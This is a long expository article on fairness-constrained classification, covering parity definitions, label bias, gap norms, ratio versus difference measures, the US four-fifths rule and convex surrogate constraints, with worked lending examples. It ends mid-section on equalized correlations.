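# Fairness-constrained classification: limiting gaps between groups during training, and how this compares with minimising the worst group's risk

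## Groups, errors and measures of discrimination

Fairness-constrained classification is a branch of machine learning that trains models to make accurate decisions about people while limiting some measured difference between groups, such as women and men. These models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical attention or release before trial. A model trained only for overall accuracy can refuse creditworthy members of one group far more often than creditworthy members of another. Since the late 2000s, researchers have mostly responded by adding a limit or penalty on such differences to the training problem. An alternative, minimax training, makes the highest group error as low as possible without limiting the differences between groups. Both approaches require choosing what to measure in each group, and the possible measures often conflict.

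### A lender and two groups of applicants

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of answers. For a lender, the features might be income, debts and years in the current job, and the answers are approve or refuse. To train the rule, the lender needs past cases with a known outcome, called the label, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A loss function assigns each answer a number that measures how bad it is. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though a lender would probably assign a larger loss to a default than to a lost customer.

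Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to train. From a family F of candidate rules, it chooses the rule f with the smallest average loss on the n training cases:

minimise over f in F:  (1/n) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where xᵢ stands for the features of case i, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss. The formula contains no mention of groups. As del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out, a rule fitted in this way also absorbs whatever bias the training sample contains.

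In this invented example, a lender has 1,200 applicants, 1,000 in Group A and 200 in Group B. Suppose we know whether each applicant would repay, although no real lender could know this for all of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 630 | 70 |
| Would repay, refused | 70 | 30 |
| Would default, approved | 60 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 240 | 90 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, 69% in Group A (690 of 1,000) and 40% in Group B (80 of 200). The true positive rate is the share the classifier approves among people who would repay, 90% in Group A (630 of 700) and 70% in Group B (70 of 100). The false positive rate is the share it approves among those who would default, 20% in Group A (60 of 300) and 10% in Group B (10 of 100). Group risk is the average loss on the members of one group. With zero-one loss,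 it is the share of wrong answers, 13% in Group A (130 of 1,000) and 20% in Group B (40 of 200).

Overall risk is 170 errors in 1,200, about 14%. It is the average of the two group risks weighted by group size, so plain accuracy can improve while the smaller group does worse. One percentage point of risk is ten errors in Group A and two in Group B. A change to the classifier that lowered Group A's risk by one point and raised Group B's by four would remove ten errors and add eight, which counts as an improvement in accuracy.

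### What parity can mean

Each of these rates gives a definition of fairness that requires the rate to be the same in every group. Y is the true label (1 for repaid), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approved) and S is the group.

- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, asks for equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).
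- Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the same equation must hold for Y = 1 and for Y = 0.
- Equality of group risk asks, under zero-one loss, for equal shares of wrong answers: P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = A) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = B).

The lender's classifier fails all four. The gap is 29 percentage points in selection rate, 20 in true positive rate, 10 in false positive rate and 7 in group risk. Group B has the lower false positive rate, so on that one measure the lender is stricter with Group B and mistakenly approves a smaller share of its defaulters.

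Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in response to two objections to demographic parity, which they repeated. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also forbid a perfect classifier. In the table, 70% of Group A and 50% of Group B would repay, so a lender with perfect foresight would approve those percentages. To equalise the selection rates, that lender would have to make at least 40 mistakes, and could keep to that minimum by lending to 40 people in Group B who will default. Equalized odds always permits the perfect classifier, and it also permits unequal selection rates. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*,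 note that if women really do repay more often than men, a lender may refuse men more often and still comply.

The conflict follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Call the share of a group with a positive label its base rate, b. Then

selection rate = b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in selection rate equals the gap in base rate multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. If Group B had Group A's rates of 90% and 20%, the lender would approve 55% of Group B and 69% of Group A. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make it useless.

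Group risk follows a similar formula, with b multiplying the share of repayers whom the lender wrongly refuses. Equalized odds does not generally imply equal misclassification rates, although del Barrio and colleagues state that it does. If the lender approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, Group A's risk is 13% and Group B's is 15%, because Group B contains more defaulters and the classifier misclassifies defaulters more often than repayers. Equal risk does not imply equal treatment either. If the lender made 26 errors in Group B, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid, both groups would have a risk of 13%, but the lender would refuse 26% of creditworthy applicants in Group B and 10% in Group A.

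### Which way is better?

Other things being equal, nobody wants to belong to the group for which the classifier is wrong more often. It therefore makes sense to call the group with the highest risk the worst-off group and to try to lower its risk. The minimax objective needs a measure like error, for which people agree whether higher or lower is better.

A higher selection rate is not always better. Approving more loans helps applicants who can repay but may harm those who cannot, and in a court a positive prediction of reoffending can mean detention. Maximising the lowest selection rate also has a trivial solution, which is to approve everyone. Maximising the lowest true positive rate has the same defect, since approving everyone raises it to 100% in every group, so it must be balanced against the false positive rate or the overall loss. Parity constraints can compare two selection rates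 without anyone deciding what the rates ought to be. This is an advantage, but also a reason for suspicion, because equal rates satisfy the constraint at any level.

### When the labels are wrong

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and equality of group risk all compare decisions with a label, so faults in the label affect these measures. Demographic parity uses no label. Even an honest lender lacks some labels, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in criminal justice, where researchers can see whether a defendant is re-arrested only if the court did not detain that person.

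A label can also reflect somebody's prejudice. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of police who search members of a minority on weaker suspicion than they require for whites. If the training label is whether the police searched someone, a model that reproduces the label perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalized odds while reproducing the officers' double standard.

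The harm done by bad labels depends on how the errors arise. If clerks entered one in five of Group B's repayers in the table, chosen at random, as defaulters, the records would show 80 repayers, of whom the lender approved 56, so the true positive rate would still be 70%. They would also show 120 defaulters, of whom the lender approved 24, so the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 20% and the recorded gap with Group A in this rate would disappear. Group B's recorded risk would rise from 20% to 24%. A minimax method trained on these records would partly be fitting the clerks' mistakes.

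Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the general rule for label errors that are random within each combination of group and true label. The true positive rate measured on the recorded labels is a weighted average of the real true positive rate and the real false positive rate, where the weight on the false positive rate is the share of recorded positives that are really negative. When errors only turn positives into negatives, that share is zero, so equal opportunity on the recorded labels is equivalent to equal opportunity on the true labels.

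Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, were the first to prove a stronger result, that an equal opportunity constraint can improve accuracy. Under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint on the distorted data is also the most accurate classifier for the real population. Suppose the best possible rule would approve 90 people in a disadvantaged group, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would not. If two thirds of the repayers are missing from the data, 20 remain against 30 defaulters, and empirical risk minimisation will refuse them all. The constraint prevents this, because refusing every repayer in one group would mean refusing every repayer in the other, where the data are sound and doing so would clearly reduce accuracy.

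Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule approves the same fraction of each group and errs equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly, which makes the base rates equal. They also assume that positives go missing or lose their label at random. Two inequalities must also hold, which roughly require that outcomes are not too noisy and that the disadvantaged group is not too large. Sharma and Deshpande later proved that these inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They are not very demanding. For example, if the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, they hold however many positives are lost or mislabelled, as long as some remain. The assumption of equal base rates is less plausible. Blum and Stangl defend it for some settings by pointing to crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different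 rates, but it plainly fails for the lender in the table.

Demographic parity can also mislead. It is robust to wrong labels, but not when people are missing from the data. In the example of the 90, the right classifier appears to select too few members of the disadvantaged group because so many of its repayers are missing, so the constraint pushes the lender towards a different rule.

The choice of measure depends on how accurate one believes the records are. If the label is trustworthy, equalized odds and group risk are informative. If errors in the label are one-sided and roughly random, equal opportunity is the better choice. If the recorded difference between groups is largely due to discrimination, no measure built on the label will reveal that discrimination, and the case for demographic parity is strongest.

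### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute does not help

A model can usually infer the sensitive attribute, meaning the characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups, from other features. Hardt and colleagues therefore reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting that attribute from the data. In a loan application, Woodworth and colleagues suggest, housing history, languages spoken and household size could all serve as proxies, or stand-ins, for race or gender. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the combined strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features. They also distorted the training data of seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on undistorted data. Having few members of a group in the training set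 did less harm than they had expected from the literature, while proxies together with biased labels could be far more damaging. This makes sense, because a model can learn a bias against a group only if its inputs indicate who belongs to it.

In European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a minimum height in a job advertisement, which excludes more women than men without mentioning sex. An employer may defend such a rule by showing that it is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim, as with physical requirements for firefighters. Some decision-makers deliberately use a feature correlated with a protected one, such as neighbourhood in place of race, which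 is called redlining in US law.

Deleting the attribute has a further cost: without it nobody can compute any of the rates above.

### Where to intervene, and on what data

Oneto and Chiappa sort remedies for discrimination by when they act. Before training, a developer can change the data, for example by reweighting cases. During training, the developer can add a constraint or penalty to the training problem. After training, the developer can adjust the model's predictions, typically by using a different approval threshold for each group.

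Researchers have tested all three on a narrow range of datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, lists 118 uses of the Adult dataset and 81 of COMPAS.

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that this threshold lies at the 88th percentile of income among Black people and the 89th among women. They also found that moving the threshold changes both the size of the gaps between groups and how well the remedies appear to work.

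An ordinary logistic regression is right about 85% of all the people in Adult but about 92.7% of the women, mainly because the threshold is so high that "below $50,000" is nearly always the correct guess for a woman. Women are the disadvantaged group by selection rate but the better-off group by risk, so a minimax method applied to Adult would focus on reducing the risk for men.

COMPAS is a dataset of records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which journalists at ProPublica assembled to audit a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Its labels show re-arrest rather than reoffending. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a processing error had kept about 40% too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

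Barenstein's correction does not change ProPublica's finding that the tool wrongly flagged 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23.5% of white ones, because a false positive rate counts only non-reoffenders. The re-arrest problem is the more serious defect. An offender whom the police never catch is recorded as a non-reoffender, and the chance of being caught depends on where the police patrol. These errors all go in one direction, as the careless clerks' did, but they are not random, so the argument that defended equal opportunity in the clerks' case does not apply. A classifier with equal true positive rates on COMPAS flags the same share of re-arrested defendants in each group, which is not necessarily the same share of reoffenders. Bao and colleagues conclude that such data are poorly suited to benchmarking that treats the labels as the truth.

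## The gap between groups and how several gaps are combined into one number

The comparison above is between the lender's selection rates for the two groups, 69% and 40%, but one can also compare each group's rate with the overall rate. The lender approves 64% of all applicants, so Group A is about 5 points above the overall rate and Group B is about 24 points below it. Group A is closer mainly because it makes up five sixths of the applicants and so largely determines the overall rate.

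In symbols, let Mₖ(f) be a discrimination measure, such as the selection rate, for group k under classifier f, and let M(f) be the same measure for everyone. Then

gap between groups j and k:  Mⱼ(f) − Mₖ(f)

gap between group k and everyone:  gₖ(f) = Mₖ(f) − M(f)

The overall true positive rate is calculated over everyone who would repay. Ten groups give 45 gaps between pairs but only ten gaps from the overall rate, so gaps from the overall rate are easier to handle. Limiting them is also more lenient at the same tolerance. If no group may be more than 5 points from the overall rate, one group can be 5 points above it and another 5 below, which puts them 10 points apart.

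### From several gaps to one number

With two groups and one measure there is a single gap between groups and nothing to combine. With more groups, a developer who wants to limit "the" gap needs a gap norm, a rule that turns several gaps into one number. The common ones are:

- the largest gap, either between any two groups or from the overall rate, max |gₖ|;
- the sum of absolute gaps, Σ |gₖ|;
- the sum of squared gaps, Σ gₖ²;
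- the size-weighted sum, Σ pₖ |gₖ|, where pₖ is group k's share of the population.

(Strictly speaking, the sum of squares is the square of a norm in the mathematical sense. A limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other, so the distinction does not matter here.)

Suppose 1,000 people apply. The large group has 600 members, the middle group 300 and the small group 100, and their selection rates are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. That makes 300, 120 and 20 approvals, or 440 in total, so the overall rate is 0.44. The gaps from the overall rate are 0.06, −0.04 and −0.24. The table gives the value of each norm before and after either of two changes: approving ten more people in the small group, or refusing thirty more people in the large one.

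| Gap norm | At the start | Ten more approvals in the small group | Thirty more refusals in the large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two groups | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Largest gap from the overall rate | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Size-weighted sum of absolute gaps | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
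| Size-weighted sum of squared gaps | 0.0084 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |

The same classifier has a gap of 0.30 or 0.072, depending on the norm. A reader who sees only 0.072 would probably think the problem was minor.

The last two columns matter more, because a training method that limits a norm will favour the easiest ways to reduce it. Approving ten more people in the small group is the better change under most of the norms. The size-weighted sum of absolute gaps instead favours refusing thirty more people in the large group, although this helps nobody, because the large group has six times the weight despite its smaller gap. Squaring the gaps before weighting them restores the first ranking, because the 0.24 gap then counts for much more relative to the 0.06 gap.

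The size-weighted sum can barely reflect how a small group is treated. If the classifier refused all 100 members of the small group and kept its decisions for the other two groups the same, the overall rate would fall to 0.42 and the size-weighted sum would rise to 0.096, which is still within a tolerance of 0.10. When there are only two groups and one is 1% of the population, the size-weighted sum cannot exceed 0.02 whatever the classifier does.

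Weighting the gaps by group size is still useful. At the overall rate the large group would have 264 approvals instead of 300, so equalising the rates without changing the total means moving 36 approvals, 12 to the middle group and 24 to the small one. The size-weighted sum is exactly twice that, 72 per thousand applicants. It measures how many decisions would have to change to equalise the rates, which is useful to a lender or a regulator. It does not measure how badly the classifier treats the members of any particular group, and a small group can be treated badly with little effect on the total.

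The largest gap has the opposite weakness, because it ignores groups between the two extremes. The middle group's rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50 without changing the largest gap, so this norm gives no reason to improve that rate. The norm also depends heavily on the smallest groups, where the data are least informative, since a single decision in a group of ten people moves the selection rate by 10 percentage points.

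### The general constrained problem

All of these norms fit into one training problem. Write R(f) for the overall risk, N for the chosen gap norm and t for the tolerance. Then the developer solves

minimise over f in F:  R(f)  subject to  N(g₁(f), …, g_K(f)) ≤ t

where K is the number of gaps. This is ordinary risk minimisation with a parity constraint. To specify it, someone has to choose the discrimination measure, the norm and the tolerance, and the choice of measure usually gets most of the attention.

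The choice of norm makes no difference when the tolerance is zero, because every norm in the table is zero only when every gap is zero, so they all permit the same classifiers. When the tolerance is positive, as it nearly always is in practice, different norms permit different sets of classifiers. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, knew of only one work that imposed exact equality, while most studies allowed some slack.

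The slack is needed because few classifiers can satisfy the constraint exactly on a finite sample, as Woodworth and colleagues illustrate with a small example. Suppose the training data contain two people from one group who would repay and three from another. A classifier that gives each person a definite answer can approve 0%, 50% or 100% of the two, and 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the three, so the only rates the groups can share are 0% and 100%. If the same is true of the people who would default, the only classifiers that satisfy equalized odds exactly on the sample are those that approve everyone, refuse everyone, make no mistakes or get every case wrong. With larger samples, the groups' rates can be closer, but they can still seldom be made exactly equal.

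### Equalized odds as a single number

Even with two groups, equalized odds produces two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Woodworth and colleagues combine them by taking the larger. They call a classifier α-discriminatory if

max over y in {0, 1} of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B)| ≤ α

The lender's gaps are 0.20 among repayers and 0.10 among defaulters, so the lender is 0.20-discriminatory. Reducing the gap among defaulters to zero would not change that figure.

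The definition uses conditional probabilities, comparing outcomes for repayers in one group with outcomes for repayers in the other. An alternative is to compare joint probabilities, such as the probability that a random applicant belongs to Group B, would repay and is refused. Woodworth and colleagues reject this because a joint probability cannot exceed the share of the population it describes. Suppose the tolerance α is 0.10 and repayers in Group B make up 1% of all applicants. Refusing every one of them changes the joint probabilities by at most 0.01, a tenth of the tolerance, so a classifier could do this and still satisfy the constraint. Woodworth and colleagues add that conditional rates give developers an incentive to collect enough data on minorities, since a few cases are not enough to show that a rate is within the tolerance.

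The size-weighted sum has the same fault. For selection rates, the weighted gap pₖgₖ equals P(Ŷ = 1, S = k) − P(Ŷ = 1) × P(S = k), which is a difference between joint probabilities. A developer can therefore reintroduce the problem without noticing, by averaging over people instead of groups.

### Differences and ratios

So far, we have measured every gap by subtraction. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flags 2% of the Black defendants who will not reoffend and 1% of the white ones. Subtraction gives a gap of only 0.01, even though the tool makes this mistake twice as often for Black defendants.

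Yeh and colleagues use this example to argue for ratios. They define the ratio measure as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that zero again means equality, and they prove that

ratio measure = difference ÷ larger of the two rates

Here the ratio measure is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5. Since a rate cannot exceed 1, the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. A classifier that satisfies a tolerance on the ratio measure therefore also satisfies it on the difference, but the reverse does not hold.

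They also drew the parameters of a logistic regression at random 1.5 million times for each setting they tested, and computed both measures on COMPAS and on LIAR, a dataset of political statements marked as true or false and grouped by the speaker's party. For gaps in accuracy, the two measures lay close to a straight line, so it hardly matters which one a developer uses. For false positive and false negative rates, the points spread widely, and the same difference could go with very different ratios. Most randomly drawn models are bad, so this is not evidence about the classifiers people would deploy, but the formula shows that the same problem can arise for any rate that can get close to zero.

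Researchers seem to have little reason for their habit of using the difference instead of the ratio. Yeh and colleagues asked five sets of researchers who had used one of the two measures in training, and all five said they chose the difference because earlier papers had. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a specific reason to prefer the difference.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) compares group risks by their ratio, partly because epidemiologists express excess risk this way and partly because a limit on the difference implies no useful limit on the ratio. If the difference is at most ν and the lower risk is a, the ratio can be as high as 1 + ν/a, which grows without bound as a approaches zero. For example, risks of 0.51 and 0.50 have a ratio of 1.02, while risks of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 2, although both pairs differ by 0.01.

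Than also points out that the difference can shrink while the ratio grows. Suppose two groups have risks of 20% and 10%, and a better model lowers them to 12% and 4%. The difference falls from 10 points to 8, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Than regards this as an increase in proportional inequity that the difference hides, though it is less clear that anyone should object to this increase.

 The worse-off group gained 8 points and the better-off group 6, and a limit on the ratio could have blocked an improvement for both.

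Ratios also have the drawback that chance can dominate them when both risks are tiny. If a classifier makes two mistakes in one group of 100 and one in another group of 100, the ratio is two because of a single mistake. Than therefore sets a floor c and divides by c whenever the lower risk is below it. As a result, the measure is no longer a pure ratio when the lower risk is very small, which is where the argument for ratios was strongest.

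The other drawback is that a ratio depends on whether one counts the good outcome or the bad one. The lender approves 90% of repayers in Group A and 70% in Group B, so Group B's approval rate is 78% of Group A's. It refuses 10% and 30%, so Group B's refusal rate is three times Group A's. The difference is 20 points for both approvals and refusals. Anyone who constrains a ratio therefore has to choose which outcome to count, and that choice can matter as much as the tolerance.

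My own sense of the literature aside, the sensible division is by what a gap is supposed to represent.

The difference between two groups' rates measures how much extra harm one group suffers. It is the same, ten more people wrongly flagged per thousand, whether the rates are 51% and 50% or 2% and 1%. The ratio of the rates measures how unevenly the risk of harm falls, which is more informative when the harm is rare and the groups are large enough to measure it.

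### The 80 percent rule

The best-known limit on a ratio is the four-fifths (or 80 percent) rule in US employment law. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 1978). The Guidelines treat a hiring procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, typically by showing that it predicts or measures job performance.

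In the example with three groups, the middle group's rate is exactly 80% of the large group's. The small group's is 40%, which fails by a wide margin, and the rule does not give this failure less weight because the group is small. The gap allowed in percentage points shrinks as jobs become harder to get, from 10 points when the highest selection rate is 50% to 1 point when it is 5%. The rule compares selection rates, not rejection rates, so an employer who hires 98% of men and 90% of women passes easily while rejecting women at five times the rate of men.

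Computer scientists often turn the rule into a hard constraint, and Than describes it as a requirement, but the text allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and one of four women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.5, but hiring one more woman would make it 1. The agencies also look at the whole hiring process first, and usually leave its components alone if the overall result passes. A classifier that screens CVs is only one component, so constraining its selection rates is neither necessary nor sufficient for the employer to pass.

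The rule's legal standing has weakened considerably. It is part of disparate-impact law, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. The Office of Legal Counsel then advised the EEOC, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. It argued that liability based on unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, and that disparate impact should be used only to identify practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination. Its detailed criticism concerned the validation requirements, and it acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect.

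OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind the Guidelines, and the proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though no final rule had yet appeared. It also reported that, according to the EEOC, the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

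Repealing the Guidelines would not end disparate-impact liability, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers. The Supreme Court read that liability into Title VII in 1971 and Congress wrote it into the text in 1991, and a Justice Department opinion cannot change the ruling or the statute. Employers would, however, lose an official threshold. A developer who sets a ratio tolerance of 0.8 today is following a long-standing convention, but that does not guarantee compliance with the law.

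### How well "the norm of discrimination gaps" describes earlier work

The idea that a gap norm is common to this research comes from critics of the approach. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) write that the fairness literature "has focused on putting constraints on the norm of discrimination gaps". They instead minimise the largest group risk, which is a norm of the risks themselves, not of the gaps between them.

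They cite four works, which the description fits to varying degrees. It fits Woodworth and colleagues closely, since α-discrimination is the largest-gap norm applied to two gaps, and the first step of their training method limits such gaps on the sample. It fits the two works by Zafar and colleagues less well. Yeh and colleagues credit them with a condition on the ratio of selection rates, which limits a gap only if the gap is divided by the larger rate. The fourth work, by Creager and colleagues, is about learning a fair representation of the data, on which others can then train classifiers, so the description fits its aim better than its method.

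The phrase is still a useful summary of what these researchers want to make small, but it describes less reliably what their algorithms compute. Selection rates and error rates jump as a classifier's parameters change, so many methods limit a smoother quantity instead.

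## Convex stand-ins for parity constraints

### Why rates are hard to constrain

Most classifiers compute a score for each person and approve everyone whose score is zero or higher. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = θ·x, where θ stands for the weights, including an intercept that shifts everyone's score by the same amount. The selection rate depends only on how many scores reach zero. If the lender changes θ slightly, Group B's selection rate stays at 40% until somebody's score crosses zero, when it jumps by half a percentage point. Training algorithms improve the objective by making small changes to θ, and a small change usually has no effect on a selection rate.

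Rates also make the training problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the loss is bowl-shaped, and if two settings of θ satisfy the constraints, so does every setting between them. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill then reaches the best solution. Suppose everyone in Group A earns $40,000, everyone in Group B earns $20,000, and the lender approves incomes above some threshold. The lender approves everybody at a threshold of $10,000 and nobody at $50,000, so the gap is zero in both cases. At $30,000, halfway between them, the lender approves all of Group A and none of Group B, so the gap is 100 percentage points.

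Zero-one loss has the same two defects, so algorithms usually optimise a better-behaved function instead, called a surrogate. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score f(x), the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). Both are convex and fall steadily as a score on the wrong side of zero moves towards the correct side.

This remedy is harder to apply to a gap, because a gap is a difference. Suppose we replace each group's selection rate with the group's average of some function φ of the score, and limit Group A's average minus Group B's. For the limit to be convex, φ has to be convex for Group A, whose average we add, and concave for Group B, whose average we subtract. Only a straight line is both, so the best-known surrogates compare the groups' average scores.

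### The hardness theorem

Woodworth and colleagues proved that, given an assumption from complexity theory, no fast algorithm can handle the true rates in every case. Their target is the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss among those whose decisions satisfy equalized odds. An algorithm succeeds if it finds any classifier, linear or not, whose hinge loss is within ε of the target's and whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by at most α. When ε and α are both below 1/8, every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the constraint, since minimising the hinge loss of a linear classifier is easy without it.

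The assumption is that refuting random K-XOR formulas is computationally hard. Such a formula is a long list of randomly generated statements, each about whether an odd or an even number of some K true-or-false variables are true. Refuting it means certifying that no assignment of the variables comes close to satisfying the whole list.

Amit Daniely had already used this assumption to show that another problem is hard. The task is to take a dataset that some linear rule classifies with few errors and find any rule that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Woodworth and colleagues treat such a dataset as one group and add a second group whose features take only two values. They choose the probabilities of those values so that a classifier with a low hinge loss and nearly equal odds must also predict well in the original group. If the best linear rule errs on a share ℓ of the original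 data, the classifier errs on at most (15/16)ℓ + 47/128. When ℓ is below 10%, this is below 47%, which is better than a coin toss. A fast algorithm for fair classification would therefore solve Daniely's problem quickly.

This worst-case result relies on data that a lender would never encounter. It rules out a fast method with a guarantee for every dataset, but methods that track the true rates can still work well on ordinary data.

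### The covariance between group and score

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed a surrogate for the gap in selection rates: the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, where the score is zero. For a linear model they use the score θ·x, which is proportional to that distance. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to Group A and 0 otherwise, and let p be Group A's share of the N people. The covariance is the average of (z − p) × f(x) minus the average of (z − p) times the average score. Deviations from an average always average zero, which eliminates the subtracted part and leaves

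Cov(z, f) = (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − p) θ·xᵢ

This is linear in θ, so limiting it in both directions keeps the training problem convex.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the groups' mean scores, m_A and m_B. The average of z × f(x) is p × m_A, and the average score is p × m_A + (1 − p) × m_B. Therefore

Cov(z, f) = p × m_A − p × (p × m_A + (1 − p) × m_B) = p(1 − p)(m_A − m_B)

Limiting the covariance therefore limits the product of the difference between mean scores and a factor that depends on group size. This factor is 0.25 for two equal groups and about 0.01 when one group is 1% of the population, so the same limit allows a difference about 25 times as large in the second case. Joint probabilities had the same weakness. The covariance also depends on the scale of the weights. Halving every weight halves the covariance without changing any decision, so only a limit of zero has a fixed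 meaning.

Zafar and colleagues use the covariance in two training problems. One seeks the best accuracy under a fairness limit c:

minimise L(θ)  subject to  −c ≤ Cov(z, f) ≤ c

where L is a convex loss such as the logistic. The other seeks the best fairness under an accuracy limit:

minimise |Cov(z, f)|  subject to  L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ*)

Here θ* is the unconstrained solution and γ is the extra loss that the developer will accept. The motivation for this version is legal, since Zafar and colleagues read US law as requiring an employer who defends disparate impact as a business necessity to cause as little of it as possible at the required level of performance. They also give a version with a separate loss limit for each person, which can protect people whom the original classifier approved. All of these methods need the sensitive attribute during training but not when making decisions.

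They tested the methods on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on Bank, a dataset of 41,188 bank clients used to predict who will take out a term deposit. The groups in Bank are clients aged 25 to 60 and all other clients. On both datasets, tightening the covariance limit brought the ratio of selection rates closer to 1, often with a small loss of accuracy. An earlier method, a logistic regression with a fairness penalty, did slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on Bank, but it needs the sensitive attribute at decision time. Another earlier method, which resamples the training data, never reached a ratio of 0.8.

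The constrained classifiers closed the gap differently on the two datasets. On Adult, they moved some men to the negative class and some women to the positive class. On Bank, they only moved younger and older clients, who formed a single group, from positive to negative. This is levelling down, because it shrank the gap by making one group worse off without benefiting anyone. Zafar and colleagues objected on commercial grounds, since a bank would rather find customers than lose them. When they used the individual limits to protect approved members of the better-off group, the classifier added people from both groups to the positive class, but it was less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

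### Surrogates for gaps in error rates

In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini and colleagues (2018) sought equal opportunity by limiting the difference between the groups' mean scores among people with a positive label, such as borrowers who repaid. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that this constraint differs from the covariance constraint only by a multiplicative factor. The covariance, computed on the same people and divided by p(1 − p), equals the difference in mean scores.

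In another 2017 paper, Zafar's group measured gaps among people with a positive label using min(0, f(x)) instead of the score f(x). Anyone the classifier approves then counts as zero, and anyone it wrongly refuses counts in proportion to their distance below the boundary. This is closer to an error rate, but it is not linear, so the problem is no longer convex. Lohaus and colleagues call the resulting problem convex-concave, and algorithms for such problems are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

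Woodworth and colleagues responded to their own hardness theorem with a condition they call equalized correlations. For a score R, a label Y and a sensitive attribute S, it requires

Cov(R, S) × Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) × Cov(Y, S)

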